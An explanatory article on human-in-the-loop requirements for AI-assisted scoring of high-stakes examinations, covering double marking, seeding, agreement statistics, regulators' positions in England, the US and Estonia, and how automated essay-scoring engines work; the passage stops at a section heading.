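# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI-assisted scoring of high-stakes examinations

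## How written examinations are scored, and why there are often two readers

In examination scoring, a human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must take part in producing or approving every score, or a stated share of them. Such rules matter most in high-stakes examinations, which decide important outcomes for the candidate, such as graduation, admission to a course or a licence to practise. They concern written answers, especially essays, because a scanner can score a multiple-choice sheet against a key but an essay needs a reader. Different examination bodies call this reader a marker, rater, grader or examiner.

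The reader can also be software, anything from a statistical formula to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can score an answer when given instructions and a marking guide. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) notes that automated essay scoring is well established in the GRE, a test for admission to graduate schools, and in the TOEFL test of English. Some examination bodies let software be one of two readers but require the other to be human. This adapts an older arrangement in which both readers are people.

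### Why the reader matters

Two competent people can score the same essay differently, and how often they do depends on the question. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) compared millions of marks from ordinary examiners with the final marks for the same answers, which senior examiners had in most cases set beforehand. In physics, where most questions carry six marks or fewer and have fairly objective answers, the two marks were identical in about 95% of some 2.2 million comparisons in 2015. Across all subjects, the chance of an exact match fell steeply as the maximum mark for a question rose.

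Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's *Marking consistency metrics*, an update on the summer 2017 examinations, extended the comparison to final grades. The probability that a candidate receives the grade that the senior examiners' marks would give ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature qualification. These figures are somewhat harsh, because the exam boards record a single "definitive" mark even where several marks are defensible. In every qualification, the probability of receiving that grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95.

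Test theory describes the situation with a short equation:

observed score = true score + error

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) defines the true score of a response as the expected value of its human ratings, which is the average it would get from an endless supply of qualified readers. If that average is 3.4 on a six-point scale, a reader who gives a 4 has an error of +0.6, and a reader who gives a 3 has an error of −0.4. Nobody can observe the true score, and several readings only give a better estimate of it.

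A true score in this sense can still be unfair. If every reader marks down untidy handwriting, the penalty is part of the average and therefore part of the true score. Only the scatter of individual readers' scores around the average counts as error.

Reliability is the extent to which a score would stay the same with another reader, another task or another occasion. Formally, it is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. Readers are only one source of error. A candidate might have done better on a different essay question or on a different morning, and rereading the same essay cannot correct for that.

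The equation also shows why a second reader helps. Averaging two readings leaves the true score unchanged, but the errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, the error variance halves. If true scores account for 64% of the variance in single readings, the reliability of an average of two readings is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36/2), or 0.78. A third reader raises it to 0.84 and a fourth to 0.88, so each extra reader adds less than the one before. These figures assume independent errors. If two readers always make the same error, averaging their scores does not reduce it.

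### Double marking in New York

In double marking, two readers score the same answer independently, and the examination body forms the result from both scores. New York State does this for the essays in its Regents Examinations, which high-school students take towards their diplomas. The New York State Education Department's *Directions for Scoring Regents Examinations* (2026) sets out the procedure for English, where students write an argument essay worth up to 6 points and a shorter text analysis worth up to 4.

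Teachers score the essays. Just before they start, they study the scoring guide with two sample essays for each score level, score five practice essays alone and discuss the results. A coordinator then pairs them and hands out the essays in bundles of 20 to 25. Each teacher scores one bundle, records the scores on a separate sheet, keeps the sheet and swaps bundles with the partner. Nobody may write a score or a correction on an essay, so the second reader can't see what the first one thought. The Department suggests four to five minutes for each argument essay.

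The coordinator then compares the two scores. If they match, that is the student's score. If they are one point apart, the student gets the average, so a 2 and a 3 become 2.5. A gap of two points or more reaches the discrepancy threshold, and the essay goes to a third teacher for adjudication. The student then gets the median of the three scores, which limits the effect of a single extreme score. If two of the scores agree, the median is the score they share, and if all three differ, it is the middle one. Scores of 2 and 4 followed by a 4 give a 4, and so do scores of 2 and 5 followed by a 4.

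Small differences between readers matter because the school multiplies the argument essay's score by four before adding it to a total out of 56. A reader who scores the essay one point too low lowers the student's total by four points if reading alone, or by two if a second reader scores it correctly.

Teachers may not score the papers of students they currently teach for that examination. New York's Board of Regents approved this ban in October 2011 and applied it from the 2012–13 school year, according to OCM BOCES's *Scorer Requirements for Regents Examinations*, a notice from a regional education agency. Once an essay has had its required readings, the school may not score it again, whatever the final result. A school that suspects widespread mis-scoring needs written permission from the New York State Education Department to reopen the papers.

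A discrepancy threshold detects disagreement between readers, which is an imperfect sign of error. If two teachers both score a fluent but empty essay two points too high, their scores match and no third teacher reads it.

### One marker and planted answers in England

England's main school examinations are GCSEs, which pupils usually take at sixteen, and A levels, usually at eighteen. Most answers are marked only once. Marking must be done in a short time, and Williamson reports that marking every script twice is not considered efficient or feasible. The exam boards focus instead on checking the markers.

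Their usual method is seeding. Before marking opens, senior examiners choose some of the candidates' answers, agree a definitive mark for each and set a tolerance around it. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) gives the example of an 8-mark question with a definitive mark of 6 and a tolerance of one mark either way, so a marker may give 5, 6 or 7. The marking system then inserts these "seeds" into the marker's on-screen queue, where they look like any other answer. Rhead and colleagues put the typical seeding rate at about 5%. A marker who goes outside the tolerance has to stop marking that question while a team leader reviews the work and gives feedback. After repeated failures, the board may permanently reassign the question to another marker. The candidate who wrote the seed receives the definitive mark, whatever the marker gave.

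For longer answers, some boards also double-mark a random sample, with neither examiner seeing the other's mark. Boards differ in how they decide the final mark. One approach is to give the candidate the higher of the two marks unless they differ by more than the tolerance. Another is to always have a senior examiner as the second reader and use that examiner's mark.

Seeding and full double marking guard against different errors. Seeding exposes markers who are habitually harsh, lenient or careless while there is still time to act. It does little to catch an occasional misjudgment by a good marker, which then affects the candidate's result. Double marking reduces this random error for every candidate but requires a second reading of every answer.

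### What a second reading gains and costs

Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes two ideas of a correct mark behind these systems. The British hierarchy treats the most senior examiner's mark as the truest, while double marking accepts that examiners can legitimately differ and that a student may have no single true score. The researcher Wiseman took the second view in a 1949 study of the 11-plus, the entrance examination for English grammar schools. Four examiners read each essay, and Wiseman argued that differences between them gave a truer all-round picture of the pupil, as long as each examiner was self-consistent.

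The older studies strongly support using a second reader. In a 1964 experiment, four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts. Individual teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average, and the mean marks of pairs of teachers correlated at 0.84. The true-score equation gives 0.78 for pairs with no teacher in common, but the experimenter combined each teacher with every other, so some pairs shared a teacher, which would raise the correlation. A 1971 study of another biology essay compared one, two, three and four readers and found that reliability rose most between one reader and two, as the equation predicts.

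In 1969 an English exam board had examiners mark two A-level general studies papers twice and added the marks together. If the board had used only the first set of marks, 6.9% of students would have received a different grade, and with only the second set, 7.3% would have. So for about one student in fourteen, the grade depended on whether there was a second reader, though we can't tell from these figures how many of the changed grades were more accurate.

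Newer studies find much smaller benefits from double marking. In a 2005 study, examiners double-marked 100 scripts from GCSE English and AS business studies. Pairing examiners at random brought their marks slightly closer to the senior examiner's, but the improvement was significant for at most a quarter of the examiners, and one examiner's marks moved further away. A much larger analysis of 512,224 marks from live GCSE and A-level marking in six subjects found only small gains in reliability and minimal gains in students' chances of receiving their true grades.

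Ofqual suggests that the change may reflect how the examinations have changed since the 1980s. The design of the newer studies probably matters too. The 2005 study took the senior examiner's mark as the standard, but averaging two ordinary examiners' marks moves the result towards the examiners' consensus, which can differ from the senior examiner's mark. The large analysis looked at individual questions of many types, including short ones that leave readers little to disagree about. Its small average gain is therefore weak evidence about long essays, and Ofqual left open the possibility that particular subjects would benefit more.

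Exam boards in England processed around 16 million GCSE and A-level scripts in the summer of 2012. Marking every script twice would have required twice as many examiners, when the boards already struggled to find enough to mark each script once. Recruiting many beginners at once could also make marking worse. Examiners' pay is already among the boards' largest expenses, and candidates' entry fees would have to cover the additional pay and new computer systems. Examiners are often hardest to recruit in the more subjective subjects, which are the most likely to benefit from double marking. Ofqual concluded that better question papers and mark schemes would improve reliability more, for far less money.

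Ofqual's review lists among future possibilities a 2004 suggestion that a human examiner and writing-assessment software could each mark every script. This would provide a second reading without a second examiner.

### Reliable scores that are not valid

Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. A score can be highly reliable without being valid. If two readers score essays by counting the words, they will agree on every essay, but their scores will measure length, which is a poor indication of the quality of an argument. Reliability still limits validity, because a score made up mostly of error cannot measure anything well.

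In 1967 Cox, a critic of double marking, called multiple marking "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". According to a statistical reply two years later, this objection applies only when examiners are each very consistent but disagree strongly with one another. By this argument, when examiners agree fairly well, their combined mark is a valid expression of their consensus. This answers Cox, but the examiners may still share a mistaken idea of good writing. In a 2001 study, teachers scoring Chinese students' English essays gave scores that did not differ significantly, but their reasons for those scores differed greatly.

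Williamson cites a 2013 comparison that rated human readers better at covering the whole of the intended ability, and the automated systems of that period better at scoring consistently. Those systems always gave the same answer the same score, but may have missed part of what the examination was meant to measure. LLMs have weakened the advantage in consistency, because an LLM may score the same answer differently on a second reading.

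### Two measures of agreement

Researchers who compare an automated reader with a human one rely heavily on two statistics. The first, the standardised mean difference (SMD), measures how much more generous one reader is than the other overall. It is the average automated score minus the average human score, divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of the human scores. Some researchers use a spread pooled from both readers instead. Casabianca and colleagues studied one writing task scored from 0 to 2. The human average was 1.43 with a standard deviation of 0.63, and the automated average was 1.42, so the SMD was −0.01/0.63, or about −0.02, which is tiny.

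An SMD near zero shows only that the software's average score is close to the human average. Software that shuffled the human scores at random among the candidates would have an SMD of exactly zero.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the two readers answer by answer:

QWK = 1 − (sum of weighted observed disagreements) / (sum of weighted disagreements expected by chance)

The weight is the square of the gap between the two scores, so a one-point disagreement counts 1, a two-point disagreement 4 and a three-point disagreement 9. Disagreements "by chance" are those that would occur if each reader gave the same number of each score as before but ignored the essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

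In a hypothetical example, two readers each score the same 100 essays from 1 to 3. They agree on a 1 for 20 essays, a 2 for 40 and a 3 for 20. The other 20 essays divide equally among the four possible one-point disagreements. The figures in brackets in the table are the numbers expected by chance.

| | Reader B gives 1 | Reader B gives 2 | Reader B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A gives 1 | 20 (6.25) | 5 (12.5) | 0 (6.25) | 25 |
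| Reader A gives 2 | 5 (12.5) | 40 (25) | 5 (12.5) | 50 |
| Reader A gives 3 | 0 (6.25) | 5 (12.5) | 20 (6.25) | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Each bracketed figure is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The two readers differed by one point on 20 essays, each with a weight of 1, for a weighted total of 20. Chance alone would produce 50 one-point disagreements with a weight of 1 and 12.5 two-point disagreements with a weight of 4, for a weighted total of 100. QWK is therefore 1 − 20/100 = 0.80. Exact agreement is also 80%, by coincidence.

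A different kind of disagreement can change QWK without changing exact agreement. Suppose the readers still agree on 80 essays and still give 25 1s, 50 2s and 25 3s each, but on the remaining 20 essays one gives a 1 and the other a 3. Exact agreement stays at 80%, but the weighted disagreements rise to 20 × 4 = 80 and QWK drops to 0.20. The readers' totals match, so each must give the higher score on 10 of those 20 essays, and the SMD is zero in both cases.

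QWK is also limited by the quality of the human scores that serve as the standard, as Casabianca and colleagues point out. Software that always gave the true score would still disagree with a human reader who did not. A high QWK also does not establish validity. Williamson gives essay length as an example of a feature that may bring automated marks closer to human ones without being part of the ability that the examination is meant to test.

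### Four roles for AI

AI can enter this process in four roles, which differ in how directly its score affects the candidate's result.

When software is the sole reader, its score is the one that counts. Texas uses software this way for most written answers in its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that software alone scored 72.2% of 9.69 million reading and language arts answers. Human readers scored the rest without seeing the software's score, and their scores were final. In England, using AI as the sole marker would break Ofqual's rules.

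When software is one of the two readers, it replaces one teacher in a pair like New York's. Its score is contributory, meaning that the examination body counts it in the result along with the human's. If the two scores differ widely, the answer may go to another person.

Software can check a human reader's work by producing a check score, which never counts toward the result. If a person gives an essay a 4 and the software also gives it a 4, the person's score stands. If the software gives it a 2, a second person reads the essay.

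To monitor human readers as a group, the software scores answers in bulk so that supervisors can see whether some markers, or a whole panel, are becoming harsher or more lenient. Williamson suggests that markers whose scores differ greatly from the software's could be sent for further training. This resembles seeding, but it could cover every answer, whereas seeds typically make up about 5%. The software's mark is a weaker standard, though, because unlike the mark on a seed, it has not been agreed by senior examiners.

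## What examination bodies allow and what they forbid

In England, Ofqual prohibits exam boards from letting AI alone decide a candidate's mark. The rule applies far beyond school examinations. Ofqual regulates 248 awarding organisations, the bodies that set and certify qualifications, and counts 11.8 million certificates for 2024–25 (Ofqual, 2026). Estonia's examinations agency and the body that writes the US bar examination also require a human role. Each of the three words its requirement differently, which affects whether a person must read every answer.

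### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual's April 2024 policy paper makes clear that an exam board would break the regulations by letting AI alone mark a student's work (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual had announced this position in a letter to all awarding organisations in September 2023, and gave two grounds for it.

Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation, traces this requirement in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". If software alone marks a script, the script has had no assessor. Williamson notes that Ofqual's General Conditions, which awarding organisations must follow, also require marking criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently.

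The second ground is the risk of unfairness. Ofqual fears that AI marks could be biased or inaccurate, and that nobody could see how the software arrived at them. It calls this view precautionary. It took a similar position on invigilation in December 2023, when it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only remote invigilator was unlikely to comply.

Evidence that an AI system marks accurately and without bias would weaken the second of these two grounds, and Ofqual says it would need more evidence before it could accept AI as a sole marker. But such evidence would not satisfy the requirement for human judgement, which Ofqual would have to change to let AI mark alone. Ofqual leaves room for this in the policy paper, where it says it may add, remove or amend rules.

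Under the policy, Ofqual follows a government white paper and counts software as AI only if it is "adaptive", meaning it can go beyond the purpose its designers had in mind, and "autonomous", meaning it can make decisions without a person. A program that can only apply marking tables set by human experts falls outside this definition.

It is less clear how this applies to an older essay-scoring program that uses a fixed statistical formula fitted to human marks. The formula doesn't adapt during marking, but no expert chose each of its weights. Williamson discusses "AI and automated marking systems" together, so he doesn't need to say which kind of system this is. The working paper points out that experts can fully interpret how the older feature-based programs produce a mark, which they can't do for an LLM. Ofqual's complaint about transparency is therefore weaker for those programs, but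 the complaint that no person has judged the answer applies just as much.

### The reasons Ofqual added in 2026

Ofqual restated the ban in January 2026. Its blog post *Using AI in marking* (2026), published with Williamson's working paper, calls AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". In *Ofqual boss* (2026), an article for the education magazine Tes, chief regulator Bauckham acknowledged why AI marking appeals to overworked teachers and set out the obstacles to using it in national qualifications.

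The blog post emphasizes trust more than the 2024 policy did. Ofqual describes high-stakes qualifications as a social contract. In its account, students work for years expecting trained human examiners to mark their papers, and a qualification has value only while employers and others have confidence in it. This argument depends on public expectations, so it would lose much of its force if students came to accept AI marking, even if the software stayed the same.

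Ofqual also argues that students who exercise their right to challenge a mark need some account of why they received it, and that an LLM's account may be unreliable or hard to interpret. Human examiners also give imperfect reasons, as the 2001 study of Chinese students' essays showed, but they work from a mark scheme that a second examiner can apply to the same answer. Ofqual says that much remains to be agreed about what a review of an AI mark would mean.

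The further claim that current models "lack true semantic understanding" is a weaker basis for a rule, because a regulator can measure how accurately a system marks but has no agreed test for true understanding. The working paper's example models, BERT and GPT-4, are well behind those of late 2026, so its observations about what AI can do will date faster than its arguments about accountability.

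Neither document rejects AI marking in principle. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for it, given the right conditions and safeguards, but finds that the evidence doesn't support a general case. An awarding organisation would need evidence for its own qualification, covering its candidates, its question types and the ability it means to test, because a system that marks mathematics well may not mark English well. Williamson would also require more evidence the more an AI mark influences the result, so using AI as the sole marker needs much stronger evidence than using it to check examiners. The working paper also raises harms that a study of accuracy wouldn't detect. If fewer people mark, the examination system may lose the expertise it needs to set standards, and students may learn to write for the software.

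On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced its 2024 policy paper with a new version. The new summary mentions efficiency, productivity and economic growth, none of which appeared in the earlier one. The business secretary joined the education and science secretaries in requesting the new version. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. Ofqual wrote in its announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same" (reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a news item from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children), so the ban on AI as a sole marker appears to stand.

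The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Gateway Qualifications applies it to all its qualifications, including those marked this way. *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the large vocational awarding organisation City & Guilds, lets teachers use AI to help with marking and feedback under certain conditions, but they remain "fully accountable" for the marks they give. So a college tutor may consult an AI tool before deciding on a mark, but may not simply pass on the tool's mark as the result.

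### How much of the marking must be human

A ban on AI as the "sole" marker does not specify how much a person has to do. Williamson's working paper uses slightly stricter wording than the 2024 policy, saying that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. It then considers what human involvement might look like if AI did become the primary marker.

Humans could second-mark every answer or only some of them. Alternatively, human experts could read few or no individual answers and monitor the statistics of the AI's marks for signs of trouble. These arrangements offer candidates very different levels of protection. Suppose that AI marks 10,000 answers and examiners second-mark 1,000 of them. The sample may show that the AI is too harsh on one question, and the board can then correct it for everyone. But no person has read the other 9,000 answers, so AI is their sole marker in the ordinary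 sense of the term, and an isolated mistake among them will probably go unnoticed.

Williamson doesn't choose between these arrangements. The working paper treats the type and degree of human involvement needed as a key regulatory question that is still open. Ofqual has also not said whether a board could use software and a human as equal readers and average their marks. This seems to meet the requirement for human judgement, because a person would judge every answer, and the AI would be neither the sole marker nor clearly the primary one. But half of the mark would come from software whose reasoning the board might be unable to explain. Ofqual has expressed support only for using AI to help check human marking.

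Cost makes English boards less likely to pursue the question. Williamson observes that human review is difficult to add without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive. Most GCSE and A-level answers currently have only one human reader. If that person must still read every answer, adding AI marking saves no examiner time. It might make the marks more reliable, but the board would pay for it on top of its existing examiners.

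Some in the industry want Ofqual to move faster. The e-Assessment Association, a trade and professional body whose members include technology providers, welcomes the 2026 policy in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* but argues that regulation shouldn't become a barrier to progress. It points out that examinations have never relied on one person's judgement, which is why double marking and moderation exist, and that examiners get tired and drift from the standard. It wants human oversight to be part of using AI, not a reason to avoid AI.

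Its main example is a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The software automatically referred responses to a person when its confidence was lower. The agreement figure is hard to judge without knowing how many marks each question carried or how often human markers agreed with the same benchmark. Because a person reads only the referred answers, nobody checks the mistakes the software makes with high confidence, and Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems don't necessarily reflect their accuracy. If an English board used this design for live GCSE marking, AI alone would mark every answer it did not refer, which is hard to reconcile with Ofqual's rule.

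### AQA's trial of AI as a check on examiners

AQA, England's largest exam board, has explored using AI to check examiners' marking, which is the use that Ofqual favours. Tes (2024) reported that AQA would run AI on answers from that summer's GCSE and A-level examinations and compare its marks with those of senior examiners. AQA eventually aimed to identify examiners who were marking inaccurately while marking was still under way. It expected to include subjects with tens of thousands of entries. The trial was for research only, and the AI's marks could not change any candidate's result.

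The trial followed earlier work on past questions. The AI's mark matched the senior examiner's 80% of the time on GCSE biology questions worth three or four marks, and 65% of the time on longer answers worth six marks. If a match means an identical mark, some of this drop is to be expected, since human examiners also match less often on questions with more marks. The figures lack a human comparison. A 65% match rate would be good if ordinary examiners matched the senior examiner on 60% of the same six-mark answers, but poor if they matched on 85%.

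Even the lower figure might be good enough for monitoring examiners, though not for checking individual marks. An AI that matches the correct mark on 65% of answers to six-mark questions will disagree with even a perfect examiner on 35 answers in every 100, so a board that sent every disagreement to a second person would waste a great deal of time. Averages are much more informative. If the AI's errors vary by about one mark and are as often too high as too low, its average error over 400 answers will typically be only about 0.05 of a mark, so an examiner who is half a mark too harsh would stand out clearly. Even if the AI is too harsh on every script, the board can still compare examiners with one another, as long as it distributes the scripts at random.

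Running such a trial on live examinations raises the question of whether the board should correct a student's mark if the AI finds a mistake. When a journalist asked this, AQA replied that it did not yet know whether the method was robust and needed more testing before using it in real marking. It added that it was "not proposing that we replace human marking of exams with robot marking". A year earlier, the board had called AI "no good" for marking high-stakes assessments. Tom Richmond, director of the education think tank EDSK, saw enormous potential in AI because boards struggle to recruit examiners, but doubted whether it would extend to long essays in English and history. Reliable marking is hardest to achieve in those subjects. In January 2026, a year and a half after the trial, Ofqual was still calling AI "promising" for quality assurance and encouraging boards to explore it.

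### Two human readers for the US bar examination

In the United States, aspiring lawyers take a bar examination, which in most places comes from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation. The first sitting of the new version, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, was scheduled for July 2026. NCBE (2026) announced that month that 52 US jurisdictions had adopted the new examination and that ten would take part in the first sitting.

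NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), a report published two months before the exam's launch, describes a "hybrid" scoring model. Software scores the standalone multiple-choice questions, which make up 49% of the total, against a key. Written components make up the other 51%, and two trained readers appointed by the participating jurisdictions score each answer independently. If the gap between their scores exceeds the discrepancy threshold, the readers may have to discuss the answer, or a team leader or senior reader settles the score. The system keeps both original scores and the final one.

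NCBE has considered adding AI to this system. Its chief product officer, McWilliams (2025), described research into how AI could give "secondary support" to human readers. A few months later, *AI and the Bar Exam*, a column by NCBE trustee Scheer (2025), stated that the organisation had not used AI to score any operational examination. Before doing so, it would give jurisdictions at least a year's notice and explain exactly what the AI would and would not do. With that much notice, AI scoring announced in December 2026 could not begin before the February 2028 sitting.

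Scheer commits NCBE to a strict "human-in-the-loop" approach in its research on scoring, meaning that experts in law and in measurement "review, validate, and control all AI-assisted processes". This is a demanding rule about who runs the process, but it doesn't require a person to read each answer. Experts could review and validate an AI system, control its settings, and still let it score many answers unaided. The ordinary scoring rule, which requires two human readers, is currently the stronger protection. If NCBE relaxed that rule, it would need to define "human-in-the-loop" more exactly.

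Scheer's main reason is that "professional judgment simply cannot be automated". This is more absolute than Ofqual's position, which allows that evidence could change the answer. Scheer's practical reasons are that candidates and the public must be able to trust the examination that admits people to the profession, and that the new examination tests how candidates apply legal skills, which makes it harder to use AI effectively. NCBE's guidelines on responsible AI, as Scheer summarises them, deal mostly with how examination questions are written. They require any AI-generated question to be legally accurate and fair across jurisdictions and demographic groups. For scoring, there is so far little beyond the general principle and the promise of notice.

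The bar examination could gain more than GCSEs from replacing one reader with AI, because it already pays for two. Its readers also often disagree. McWilliams reports that 39% of answers needed adjudication in a field test in January 2024 and 25% in a full-length trial that October, after NCBE had improved its training and scoring guides. NCBE's later report puts the field-test figure at about 30% of double-scored answers, and neither publication explains the difference. In the October trial, readers gave the expected score to 90% of the pre-scored answers that NCBE had hidden among the others, a check similar to seeding in England.

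As a rough calculation, at an adjudication rate of 25%, every 100 answers require 225 human readings (200 first readings and 25 further ones). If AI replaced one reader and disagreed with the other as often as a second person would, the total would fall to 125. NCBE could save the same effort without AI through what McWilliams calls "proportional double grading", in which two people score only some of the answers. If a second person read one answer in five, the total would again be 125 (100 + 20 + 5). However, 80 of the 100 answers would then have a single reader, whereas with AI every answer would have two, one of them automated. Whether that second reading is worth having depends on how good the AI is and whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

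The saving may also be smaller than one would expect from the number of readings. NCBE estimates that double scoring will take about as many total hours as single scoring did under the old examination, once its readers are used to the new scoring guides.

### Estonia and Australia

Estonia's Education and Youth Board (Harno) has not yet decided whether to use AI. ERR News' *Harno*, a report from the country's public broadcaster, describes a study of whether AI could help mark the Estonian-language examination at the end of basic school. Harno will change that examination substantially in 2027 and is considering AI alongside the other changes. It has set no date for introducing AI and first wants to run technical tests and trials and hold discussions with teachers.

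Harno's representative Nele Toime has nevertheless already said that "automated grading can never become the only method of assessment" and that the human reader would always remain central. AI could support the reader and detect possible deviations in the marking. Harno hopes for faster results, fewer human errors and greater consistency.

Toime suggests that AI could suit longer open answers if examiners have agreed a clear scoring model beforehand. Harno has in mind language tasks, such as one in which students use a source text, and researchers at Tallinn University found that language models scored such work much as people did. AQA found that AI matched senior examiners less often on longer answers, but those were six-mark answers in a biology paper. The two bodies' findings illustrate why Williamson asks for separate evidence on each qualification.

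"Never" sounds firmer than Ofqual's provisional ban, but it comes from an official's statement about a system that doesn't yet exist, not from a regulation. The statement also doesn't specify how much of the work humans would do. A human could be central by scoring every answer or by supervising software that scores most of them.

Australia came closer to pairing human and machine equally when it planned to have both a computer and a human marker score the writing test in NAPLAN, its national assessment of literacy and numeracy. It dropped the plan in 2018, even though a person would have scored every test.

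### Whether two automated readers would be allowed

Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't say whether two AI systems may independently mark the same answer without a human marker, but the rest of the rule strongly implies that they may not. An exam board might argue that neither system was the sole marker. However, the January 2026 blog post refers to AI as the "sole mechanism for awarding marks", and two AI systems without a person would still be AI alone. Neither system is an assessor under Ofqual's definition, and neither supplies the human judgement that the regulations require.

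The same reasoning applies in Estonia, where scoring by two programs would make automated grading the only method. The bar examination currently requires two trained human readers, which rules out replacing both with machines. NCBE's human-in-the-loop principle alone might permit this if experts reviewed and controlled the process.

All these grounds concern the absence of a person. They would apply even if the two systems worked completely differently and never made the same mistake, so they don't settle whether a second automated reading would make a score more accurate.

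The table summarises the positions of the bodies that have stated both a role for AI and a role for people.

| Body | Permitted role of AI | Required human role | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual, England | Supporting and checking human marking; never the sole marker | Human judgement in marking decisions; the necessary amount is undecided | The regulations require it; risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency; public trust and the right to challenge marks |
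| AQA, England | Research on checking examiners, with no effect on results in the 2024 trial | Human examiners mark the papers | The board did not yet know whether the method was robust |
| NCBE, United States | Research only as of 2025; at least a year's notice before any use in scoring | Two trained readers score each written answer; experts control any AI-assisted process | Professional judgement cannot be automated; fairness, accuracy and public trust |
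| Harno, Estonia | Under study as a support for human readers; never the only method | The human reader remains central | Scoring must be reliable, transparent and fair |

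## How an automated reader produces a score, and how it can be misled

Williamson compares four kinds of automated reader: an engine that measures a fixed list of features, a neural network trained on answers that people have scored, an LLM given extra training on such answers, and a general LLM that receives only instructions.

All four need digital text. Most GCSE and A-level answers are handwritten, so software would first have to transcribe them, and any mistake in transcription carries over into scoring. No More Marking, a company that sells essay assessment to schools, found that AI transcription sometimes improves a pupil's writing by making it more coherent than the original, so the model scores a better essay than the pupil wrote. The company says it has a system to catch these errors.

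### From Project Essay Grade to LLMs

Ellis Page, a former high-school English teacher, began developing Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in late 1964. He called the qualities a reader cares about "trins", for intrinsic variables, and the features a computer can count to approximate them "proxes" (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). Apt word choice is a trin, which computers of the time could not measure. But students who choose words well also tend to use less common ones, so the share of an essay's words that are not on a list of common words can serve as a prox.

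Scoring essays this way was too expensive in the 1960s, and Page put the work aside for about two decades. Cheap desktop computers revived the idea in the 1990s. The Intelligent Essay Assessor scored its first university coursework in 1997, and IntelliMetric went on sale the next year. In February 1999 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and the TOEFL, put its own engine, e-rater, into commercial use. Neural networks came later, and by the early 2020s researchers were adapting LLMs to the task.

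### An engine that counts features

To build a feature-based engine, developers collect essays that people have already scored and choose features that a program can measure. They then use a statistical method called regression to fit a formula that gives each feature a weight. Regression finds the weights that bring the formula's scores as close as possible to the human ones, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences. To score a new essay, the program measures the same features and applies the formula.

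Here is a small engine with three features and invented weights, for essays scored from 1 to 6:

predicted score = 1.0 + 0.005 × words − 0.3 × errors per 100 words + 0.1 × percentage of uncommon words

| Essay | Words | Errors per 100 words | Uncommon words | Predicted score | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400 | 2 | 10% | 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.6 + 1.0 = 3.4 | 3 |
| Short but very well argued | 200 | 1 | 6% | 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.3 | 2 |
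| The ordinary essay, padded and with rarer words | 600 | 2 | 15% | 1.0 + 3.0 − 0.6 + 1.5 = 4.9 | 5 |

The formula does not measure an essay's argument. Putting the sentences of the ordinary essay in random order would not change any of the three measurements, so the essay would still score 3.4.

Such a formula can nevertheless predict human scores well. In a timed examination, students with more to say usually write more, and students who read widely know more uncommon words. Because these features accompany good writing, an engine can use them to predict a reader's score without measuring what the reader valued. Perelman compares this to entering a house with a library and concluding that the owner is well read. The guess is usually sound, but interior decorators can buy books by the foot. Similarly, a student who knows what the engine counts can supply it, as in the third essay.

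Real engines use more features. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists twelve for the 2016 version of e-rater, including grammar errors, sentence variety, vocabulary, organisation and development. Some of these features measure less than their names imply. According to Perelman, e-rater calculates organisation and development from the number of sections in an essay and their average length.

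Other features come much closer to what examiners look for. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested a feature-based system on trial examination essays from two Estonian year groups. They extracted 108 features, but their best formula for punctuation needed only three, all counts of corrections made by a grammar tool. The most informative was how often the tool inserted missing punctuation. An examiner scoring punctuation also counts mistakes, so these features measure nearly the same thing as the examiner. The researchers used features only for the five criteria that concern language and formatting, but tested LLMs on all nine, including argumentation.

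### Networks that find their own features

A neural network can learn to score essays from human-scored examples without being given a list of features. The program turns the words into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple calculations, each with adjustable weights. Before training, the resulting scores are meaningless. During training, the program compares each score with the human score, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap, and repeats this many times across all the essays. The network forms its own features in the process, but these may be combinations of thousands of numbers with no meaning to a person.

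In fine-tuning, developers train an existing LLM further on scored essays. In one common design, the model returns a probability for each possible score. If it gives 10% to a 3, 70% to a 4 and 20% to a 5, the program reports a 4.

Both methods need scored answers to the same question or similar ones. This is a serious obstacle in England, where exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. Examiners would have to mark a batch of answers to each new question before the software could start. General LLMs are appealing largely because they need no such batch. However, Williamson cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which essay-scoring models trained for one particular question tended to do better than general ones.

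### An LLM with a marking guide

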